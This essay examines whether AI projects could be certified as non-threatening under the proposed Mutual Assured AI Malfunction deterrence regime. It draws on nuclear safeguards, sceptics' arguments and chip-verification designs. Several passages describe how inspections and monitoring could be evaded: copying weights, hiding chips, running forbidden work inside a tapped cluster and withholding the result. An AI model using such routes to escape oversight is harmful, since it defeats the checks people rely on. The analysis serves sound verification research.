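# Can an AI project be certified as non-threatening when software changes fast and copies easily?

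## What a certificate would say, and why deterrence would need one

In debates about how states might deter one another from a dangerous bid for AI dominance, a certificate is a finding, by inspectors or a rival state, that a named AI project does not threaten the balance of power. No government has issued one. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where international inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium at reactors and fuel plants and report whether any is missing. Some writers on AI strategy want similar inspections of the datacenters that produce the most capable AI systems, because a state that threatens to attack dangerous projects needs a way to recognise harmless ones. Sceptics doubt that this method would work for software, which changes quickly and is easy to copy.

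### The deterrence proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither nuclear power would strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to seize AI dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

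The three want to deter attempts at a "strategic monopoly", a position so strong that one state could impose its will on all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. They argue that rivals would have a reason to step in early, because a state that lost control of the AI it was building would endanger everyone, and one that kept control would have its rivals at its mercy.

They think the most likely route to such a monopoly is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research and each generation builds the next. This differs from AI-assisted research, in which people still take part. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

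The threat escalates in steps. The first is spying on a developer's messages. The second is covert sabotage, for instance by a blackmailed insider who corrupts the training data or by hackers who quietly degrade a model during training. Next come open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, and then missile strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that this standoff doesn't require a treaty. Large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect, so in their view the standoff already exists and states only have to notice it.

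Any deterrent threat needs a red line, meaning the act or level of development that would trigger the response. The proposal defines this line less clearly than its nuclear model does. It refers throughout to "destabilizing" projects, and an intelligence recursion is the clearest candidate for the line, but it gives no number or test for one. Its table of open problems lists both defining escalation thresholds and updating verification methods as AI evolves as "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. This is a significant concession, because inspectors cannot certify that a project is below a threshold that has not been defined.

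Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell destabilizing projects from ordinary ones. Much of the work in large datacenters is commercial, such as answering customers' questions, but from outside the building it can look much like an attempt to build the next generation of AI. A rival that cannot tell the difference may hold back and miss a real attempt, or strike and destroy a consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could act as inspectors. Such a system would read code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is creating new destabilizing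 models. The report would in effect be a certificate, and neither side would learn the other's secrets.

### What there is to inspect

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, computers run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust these numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. Running the model means using the finished weights to produce answers. Each answer takes far less computation than training did, although a service with millions of users may need a great many chips. The weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's consent.

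Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the computation used for the original training. Developers use it to improve a model at a particular task, but it can also add abilities or remove safeguards. Distillation copies a model's abilities without needing its weights, by training a second model on the first one's outputs.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Chip capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, one H100 would take 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000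 of them would take about 116 days. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

These quantities matter to inspectors because chips are physical objects they can count, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium. Proposals for regulating AI therefore often set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run or a cluster of chips is regulated or banned. An exempt model is one that falls below the threshold or that inspectors have cleared, and nobody monitors it afterwards. Algorithmic progress and hidden capacity can both undermine such a scheme. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Hidden capacity is AI chips that inspectors do not know about.

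### The nuclear model

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The template for these inspection agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under its paragraph 28, the purposes of safeguards are "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons or unknown ends, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Safeguards can deter cheating without catching every case, as long as a government considering it expects to be caught in time.

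The method resembles a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material by area, recording everything that enters and leaves each one. Inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements, and seals and cameras cover the periods between visits. The technical result is only the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy of the measurement.

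Nuclear inspectors use two numbers to decide how intensively to inspect. The first is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass. The second is the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it already had the plants and had tested the process.

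| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion time determines how quickly inspectors need to detect missing material. Plutonium metal could be in a weapon within days of leaving a store, so a yearly visit would be of little use. With low-enriched uranium, inspectors have months. Physics and engineering determine these intervals, which have stayed stable enough for the agency to plan its visits around them.

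The IAEA lists several ways a state could cheat the accounts, including falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. A state may also take small amounts over many months instead of a full significant quantity at once. Even a perfect audit of declared plants would not reveal a secret one, so inspectors now also look for undeclared material and activities throughout the country. This change followed discoveries of undeclared programmes and is part of the mixed record of safeguards in practice. When inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden work, the agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. This is the closest thing in arms control to the certificate that AI deterrence would need. However, the agency says that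 absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for "credible assurances", which it reports every year.

A state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from inspection altogether, up to certain limits, but the exemption ends if the state wants to process or store that material together with safeguarded material. Any scheme that exempts some AI models would have to copy this condition or replace it.

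The inspectors have no power to punish. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. MAIM would shorten this process, because the state that reads the inspectors' report would also decide whether to sabotage the project.

### What would make a certificate credible

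By analogy with the nuclear case, a usable certificate for an AI project would need to identify the project and its sites, the red line inspectors checked it against, the date, and the margin of error. It would also need a validity period, which is how long the finding can be expected to stay true. Nuclear inspectors can estimate this from the conversion time. The AI equivalent would be the time a permitted project needs to become a forbidden one, and there is no agreed estimate of that.

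If the period is short, a single inspection is of little use. The alternative is continuous certification, in which inspectors keep a certificate in force through constant monitoring and repeated checks. This too has a precedent in arms control. Under START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock, where they examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. The later New START treaty went back to periodic inspections and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

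Inspectors may pass a project that has crossed the red line, or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Suppose they examine 100 projects, one of which is a violator, and that they catch 90% of violators but wrongly accuse 5% of innocent projects. They will raise about six alarms, five of them false, while almost every project they pass will be innocent. So where violations are rare, a pass is much more likely to be correct than an alarm. This is a problem for a regime in which an alarm may lead to an attack on a datacenter. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, but then they will miss more violations.

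A credible certificate depends on two beliefs. The rival state must trust the certificate enough to hold back from sabotage, and the would-be violator must believe that inspectors will notice cheating while there is still time to respond. Inspections might produce one belief without the other. For example, a government might comply because it fears exposure, while its rival, unable to see that fear, keeps preparing to strike. The IAEA similarly says that the assurance it provides helps dispel distrust among states, which could itself be a motive for seeking nuclear weapons. How much confidence each party needs is disputed, and MAIM's proponents have answered critics who think the regime requires too much.

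### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no regime for certifying AI projects exists, and no government has accepted inspection of its AI projects by a rival. But during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

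Within days, President Trump was even less open to working with China. In early October, he rejected appeals for the two countries to work together and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A shared testing method would help future inspectors, though each side would still be testing its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither the staffing of the incident channel nor the procedure after an alert was public.

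Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails but gave no details. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in datacenters abroad.

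Neither an incident channel nor a promise about military decisions lets a state check a rival's project. The channel depends on each government choosing to report its own failures, and the promise covers how armed forces use AI, not what their laboratories are building. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

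## The sceptics' case: a certificate is out of date when it is issued

The sceptics' argument does not depend on careless inspectors. A sceptic can grant that inspectors would examine an AI project thoroughly and reach the right answer. The trouble is that the answer could soon stop being true without anyone outside the project knowing. No single writer sets out the whole argument, but critics of MAIM and scholars of arms control have each supplied parts of it. In full, and at its strongest, it runs as follows:

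1. A certificate describes one model, at one site, on one date.
2. The danger to a rival depends on what the project's owners, or anyone else who obtains the model, can do later and in other places.
3. Three events can increase that danger without changing anything at the certified site. Someone may copy the weights and take them away. Researchers may find methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Or someone may fine-tune an exempt model until it can do things it could not do when inspectors cleared it.
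4. More frequent monitoring does not help, because inspectors watch only the sites and models that a state has declared, and all three events can happen elsewhere.
5. So a rival cannot infer from a certificate, however recent, that the project is harmless now.
6. A state that is deciding whether to sabotage a project has to judge the danger now. A certificate therefore cannot justify holding back. Nor can a failed inspection justify a strike, since the copies that matter may be somewhere else.

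Suppose inspectors clear a datacenter in March. In April an employee copies the weights of a cleared model onto a portable drive. In May a university group publishes a training method that halves the compute needed for a certain ability. In June a company whose cluster is too small to fall under the rules uses that method to fine-tune the copy. When inspectors return to the datacenter in July, they will find the same chips, logs and model. They will renew the certificate, which will be accurate about the datacenter even though a modified copy of the model now exists elsewhere.

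Continuous certification would be the obvious answer if not for step 4. Inspectors who never left the datacenter could stay up to date on everything in it and still not know about the portable drive.

States will also accept only so much monitoring. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look so alike, and overlap so much, that inspectors could not check one without learning about the other. Inspecting a leading AI model might reveal the algorithms and training data on which a country's industry and armed forces both depend, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the country's conventional forces.

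Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this difficulty reinforces itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less certain. Sceptics in the rival's government then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools may not break the cycle, because tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

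### Software and fissile material

Nuclear safeguards rest on a few physical facts about uranium and plutonium. Software shares none of them.

| Property | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Inspectors can weigh it | A file has no mass worth measuring |
| Cost of a second copy | Producing more takes reactors or enrichment plants | Little more than the price of storage |
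| Accounts | Material that leaves a store is missing from it | The original stays in place after a theft |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors can measure the material and watch its disposal | Inspectors can watch someone erase one copy, but others may exist |
| Signal | Radiation, often detectable from outside a container | No outward sign of what the model can do |

The difference in accounting matters most. If someone removes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, the accounts should come up about eight kilograms short unless the state disguises the loss. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance and there is no loss to disguise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) draws the same contrast between data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share, and computing hardware, which governments can track and restrict.

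Copying also weakens any promise to destroy a model. A government could erase one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a drive elsewhere. Proving that no copy survives is much harder than watching one being erased.

Neutron or gamma counters can detect weapon-grade plutonium from tens of metres away. The July 2025 proposal *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas inspectors at an AI datacenter would find no physical traces that separate permitted computations from prohibited ones. They could try to examine the model itself, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings cannot give another party reliable proof. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that because software is so easy to modify, inspectors would struggle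 to confirm that a piece of military equipment always runs the same model. A test result describes the file that inspectors tested, and an operator can replace that file afterwards.

Nuclear inspectors can also count on stable conversion times. A compute threshold has no comparable fixed basis, because the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Vaynman and Volpe also expect that armed forces could turn civilian AI systems into military ones in hours instead of months, since the change would mostly involve software and data. Their example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. This is evidence that armies can adapt civilian hardware fast, but the figure of hours is a forecast.

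None of this applies to chips, which are physical objects that nobody can duplicate by copying a file. The comparison counts against certifying software but leaves open whether inspectors could certify something else.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

A Cold War example shows how much a physical signal can help inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of Joseph Harahan's official history of the treaty's inspections, explains that the SS-25 sat in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher in the field, and that American negotiators worried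 such a canister might conceal an SS-20.

The SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure these from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-25 base and one SS-20 base and took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister with the benchmark. The missile passed unless the readings differed by more than 50%, in which case the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random, and the Soviet side had to open it whatever the readings.

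This worked because the question was narrow. Inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three, and both governments had agreed beforehand what each reading would mean. Inspectors did not need to know how accurate the SS-25 was or what its crew meant to aim at. The method also revealed little, since inspectors measured only the outside of the canister and the host could watch them do it.

Treaty inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement would reveal that a model is going to cause harm. They see a parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation.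 Biological research is hard to verify because it is widespread, involves many private companies, and uses the same equipment for peaceful and hostile purposes. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and develops quickly.

Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with how an AI system in a weapon or a command centre would behave in a crisis. A certificate under MAIM would instead cover whether a project is a bid for dominance. Inspectors could draw on more evidence for that, such as the number of chips involved and whether people still direct the research. The contrast with the SS-25 is therefore fair, but it counts most against certificates of a model's behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz themselves want governments to build systems for monitoring the compute that goes into military AI.

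### What the critics themselves argue

Most of the critics think that, under MAIM in its current form, states would have to recognise a dangerous project too late or with too little information. None argues that all verification is useless, and several propose ways to improve the monitoring.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, comes closest to the numbered argument. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes four problems in observing a rival's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain:

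- **Poor proxies.** Compute, chips and datacenters are the easiest things to watch, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter as much.
- **Speed.** Progress may come in bursts that are over before spies or inspectors have understood them.
- **Dispersed development.** At least a dozen American laboratories are building leading models, many of them at more than one site, and a rival would have to follow them all.
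- **Espionage.** A state that spies to monitor a project may also steal from it, and its rival may treat the spying as a provocation.

The problem of espionage is, if anything, a reason to prefer agreed inspections. The other three problems support the claim that a certificate would quickly go out of date.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. Someone who judged Chinese progress by counting chips would probably have underestimated it.

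The episode is good evidence that better methods can make a chip count misleading, but weaker evidence about certificates, because American officials were judging DeepSeek without the access that inspectors would have. R1 also narrowed the American lead without giving China a commanding one, so the surprise did not show that a state could miss a bid for dominance until it was too late to respond. Arnold concludes from the episode that MAIM "could work" if states track a wider range of indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and agree on clear thresholds for action.

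Iskander Rehman makes a related point about thresholds in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its monopoly until they saw further intelligence. Rehman, who researched the essay while at RAND, a policy research organisation, expects no equivalent of those filters when the first superintelligence goes into use.

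David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a state can deter an action only if its rival must cross a red line to take it, and if the state can monitor that line and communicate it clearly. He thinks an intelligence recursion comes too late to serve as a red line. An AI system that is allowed to write software on its own may be only a short step from one that can build a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. Abecassis calls this a short "breakout" distance, after the arms control term for the time a state needs to get from permitted activities to a weapon. He also worries about "salami slicing", in which a state automates its research so gradually that its rival never has a clear moment to object.

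Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would give a rival more time, but Abecassis sees three obstacles. Abilities tend to advance together, so a company trying only to build a better programming model will probably also produce a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. And a model can improve considerably after its original training, through further training and software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Inspectors who tested it before then would have tested a weaker system than the one its owners later use.

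Abecassis also argues that the plan for obtaining inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage. But a state that needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the red line cannot credibly threaten to enforce that line before inspections begin. It would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis regards this as close to blackmail and thinks a rival would have good reason to resist.

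Abecassis's remedy relies on verification. He wants earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Scher and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties would not trust one another. But Abecassis rejects the hope that states could let advanced AI development continue and pick out the dangerous projects in time.

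In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence lacks, or might lack, seven features of nuclear deterrence, two of which bear directly on certificates. A nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a red line, but no single moment in the progress towards superintelligence does. A nuclear attack is also visible, whereas an AI project might be underground or spread over many sites, and even one in plain view might not reveal how powerful its AI is. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work for long, since a state could rebuild its datacenters or move the training elsewhere. They still describe a treaty with better verification technology as one way to make MAIM hold.

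They also discuss the theft of weights, but as a reason to think that no state would gain a monopoly. If China could steal the leading American model, it might keep up even if its own industry could not. This complicates step 3 of the sceptics' argument, where they assume that every leak increases the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise argues that supremacy depends on the gap between states' capabilities, not on reaching a particular level. By this measure, a leak to the rival that relies on the certificate could make that rival safer, though a leak to a terrorist group would make everyone less safe.

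Daley is as critical of late detection as Abecassis is. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". He also says training compute is not "a permanent proxy" for ability, because a reasoning model can gain abilities without new training by using more computation when it runs. But he thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power and leaves evidence before the model is complete. He wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

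Vaynman and Volpe are the most pessimistic. They think efforts to control AI itself are bound to fail and that an "IAEA for AI" would be a mistake for the most general models. But even they propose that leading states and companies agree to put distinct hardware or other markers in military AI systems, so that outsiders can tell them from civilian ones.

### How long is long enough

The sceptics' argument can support the conclusion that no certificate lasts, or the stronger conclusion that no certificate lasts long enough to act on. Only the stronger conclusion would defeat deterrence, and it is easy to assume wrongly that it follows from the weaker one.

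No certificate lasts, and the same is true of every finding in arms control. The neutron readings at an SS-25 base were out of date as soon as the inspectors left, since a Soviet crew could in principle have brought in an SS-20 that night. The readings were still useful because the rest of the treaty made such a swap difficult. The Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20s under American observation, and it eliminated the last of 654 in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. The Americans could also carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year. To cheat, the Soviets would have needed a hidden missile and some confidence that no inspector would turn up.

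To be useful for deterrence, a certificate has to remain true for long enough that the rival can discover a change and respond to it. Let *B* be the breakout time, the time a permitted project needs to become a forbidden one. Let *I* be the interval between inspections, *A* the time needed to analyse the evidence and reach a decision, and *S* the time that sabotage needs to take effect. In the worst case, the project starts towards the red line just after an inspection. If the next inspection reveals the change, the rival can still stop the project as long as

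*I* + *A* + *S* < *B*.

With an inspection every 30 days, 14 days for analysis and 30 days for sabotage, the total is 74 days. If breakout takes six months, the rival has more than three months to spare. If it takes three weeks, the rival will be too late. Continuous certification, with inspectors living at the site, would reduce *I* to almost nothing, but analysis and sabotage would still take 44 days, so the rival would still be too late.

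MAIM's proponents and critics disagree mainly about the size of *B*. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would outrun any response. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take him to mean days or weeks, and answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too late a red line, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones. Abecassis proposes a similar remedy, so both sides accept that an earlier line would give states more time, but he would draw it early enough to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

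In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden breakout, unevenly across fields and probably over a longer period than some forecasters suggest. If he is right, a certificate would lose its value slowly, which would help inspectors, but there would be no obvious point at which to withdraw it. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

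The inequality covers only changes that inspectors can detect, and step 4 is about changes they cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 5% chance that a leak, a new method or fine-tuning makes a certified project dangerous. If inspectors could detect none of these events, the chance that a certificate was still true would fall to about 86% after three months and 54% after a year, however often they renewed it. If they could detect half of them, a project that had passed every check for a year would have about a 74% chance of still being harmless. If they could detect nine in ten, the chance would be about 94%. Renewal can therefore be worthwhile even if inspectors miss some changes, but they need some way of looking beyond the declared site.

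Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. His conclusion applies to AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, but a model may no longer need so many once it has been trained and copied.

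Whether a certificate can last long enough to act on therefore depends on five questions:

1. Can inspectors or intelligence agencies find hidden chips before someone uses them for a forbidden project?
2. How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall, and could limits on research slow the decline?
3. What can someone do with a leaked or copied model, particularly without a large supply of chips?
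4. How far can fine-tuning take an exempt model beyond the abilities it had when inspectors cleared it?
5. How sure does a state have to be before it holds back from sabotage, or carries it out?

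## The first reply: certify the chips, not the software

People often answer the sceptics by accepting what they say about software and proposing that inspectors certify chips instead. A certificate might read: "From 1 to 31 March, the 50,000 chips at this site did only the work their owner declared." It would not cover what a model can do.

If inspectors correctly certify that a set of chips did nothing undeclared in March, later events cannot make that false, even if a university group halves the compute needed for some ability in May. If an employee steals the weights in April, whoever receives them will need chips to run or fine-tune the copy. Either inspectors are watching those chips too, and the work will appear in their records, or the chips are hidden or belong to a cluster too small for the rules to cover. So on this view, leaks, better methods and fine-tuning threaten a rival only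 when someone has enough chips outside the inspectors' view.

### Why chips can be monitored

The best-known version of the argument is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. They pointed out that large AI clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that a government can keep them from particular buyers, which it can't do with a published algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up each one's speed. Very few companies can make them.

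The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to produce most of the world's leading AI chips. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory. A regime could in principle count chips as they leave these few factories and follow them to datacenters. The count would be less reliable for chips sold before it began and for a state that builds its own supply chain, as China is trying to do.

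In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect AI to need specialised hardware however its methods change. To keep their conclusions robust, they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split a training run across many small datacenters with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still concluded that states, which cannot verify rules on datacenter computing today, could do so after five years of serious effort.

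The case for certifying chips therefore doesn't depend on methods staying the same. But the faster methods improve, the smaller the clusters inspectors will have to cover.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared models and outputs were produced as the owner claims, that they have the properties the rules require, that known datacenters ran no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden datacenter or a large scattered collection of chips. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

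That scope may already be a little narrow. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 chips in under two months. R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025, was therefore near the lower edge of what such a regime would cover.

Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors could verify a technical rule perfectly without making anyone safer. They might prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, but the model might still be dangerous. So certifying the chips does not entirely solve the problem of expiry. The finding that the chips did only declared work stays true, but work that looked harmless in March may look dangerous in July, once people know what they can do with its results.

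Records offer a partial remedy. Under a design by Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, owners keep a full record of what their chips did, and inspectors can recheck it later with newer software or under newer rules. Inspectors could then identify a model they should not have passed, but they could not recover copies that had already left the site.

### One check, step by step

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes the design, which is meant for two rival states that don't trust each other's chips or motives. The inspecting state fears that the datacenter's owner will hide forbidden work, and the owner fears that the inspectors will steal its models.

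The check relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. An owner can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the data yet, but can't later substitute different data.

1. Inspectors install network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A user's request comes in over these links, and the model's answer goes out.
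2. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner the same signal, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving with it.
3. The owner keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which declares what the servers were doing and which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed computing facility inside the datacenter, with the details needed to repeat the work.
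5. At least three separate sets of computers in the facility check the traffic against the hashes and run the job again. The owner trusts one set, the inspectors another and a third party the last.
6. The computers compare their result with the recorded output and check that the job was within the rules, for instance that it used an approved model. If all three sets agree, the facility releases a short verdict and nothing else.

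The owner fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a hash. A mismatch between the old output and the new one is harder to interpret, because the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and the two states have to investigate.

Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To reproduce an output, inspectors need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the owner divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment while a model answers users, and the owner can log it.

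Inspectors do not need to repeat much of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance of catching a cheat. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, they will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If the owner diverted a tenth of the work, 44 checks would give a 99% chance. But the method is weak against small diversions. If only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would catch the owner about 0.3% of the time.

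### What an honest record can miss

The taps monitor only the data that crosses the edge of the cluster. They stop an owner from getting the results of forbidden work out but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, they don't directly stop the owner from running that work inside. For most purposes, blocking the results is just as good, because nobody can use results they can't retrieve. An intelligence recursion may be an exception, because all the research could happen within one building. The owner would have to smuggle out only the final model, or perhaps just wait to use it until the inspectors had gone.

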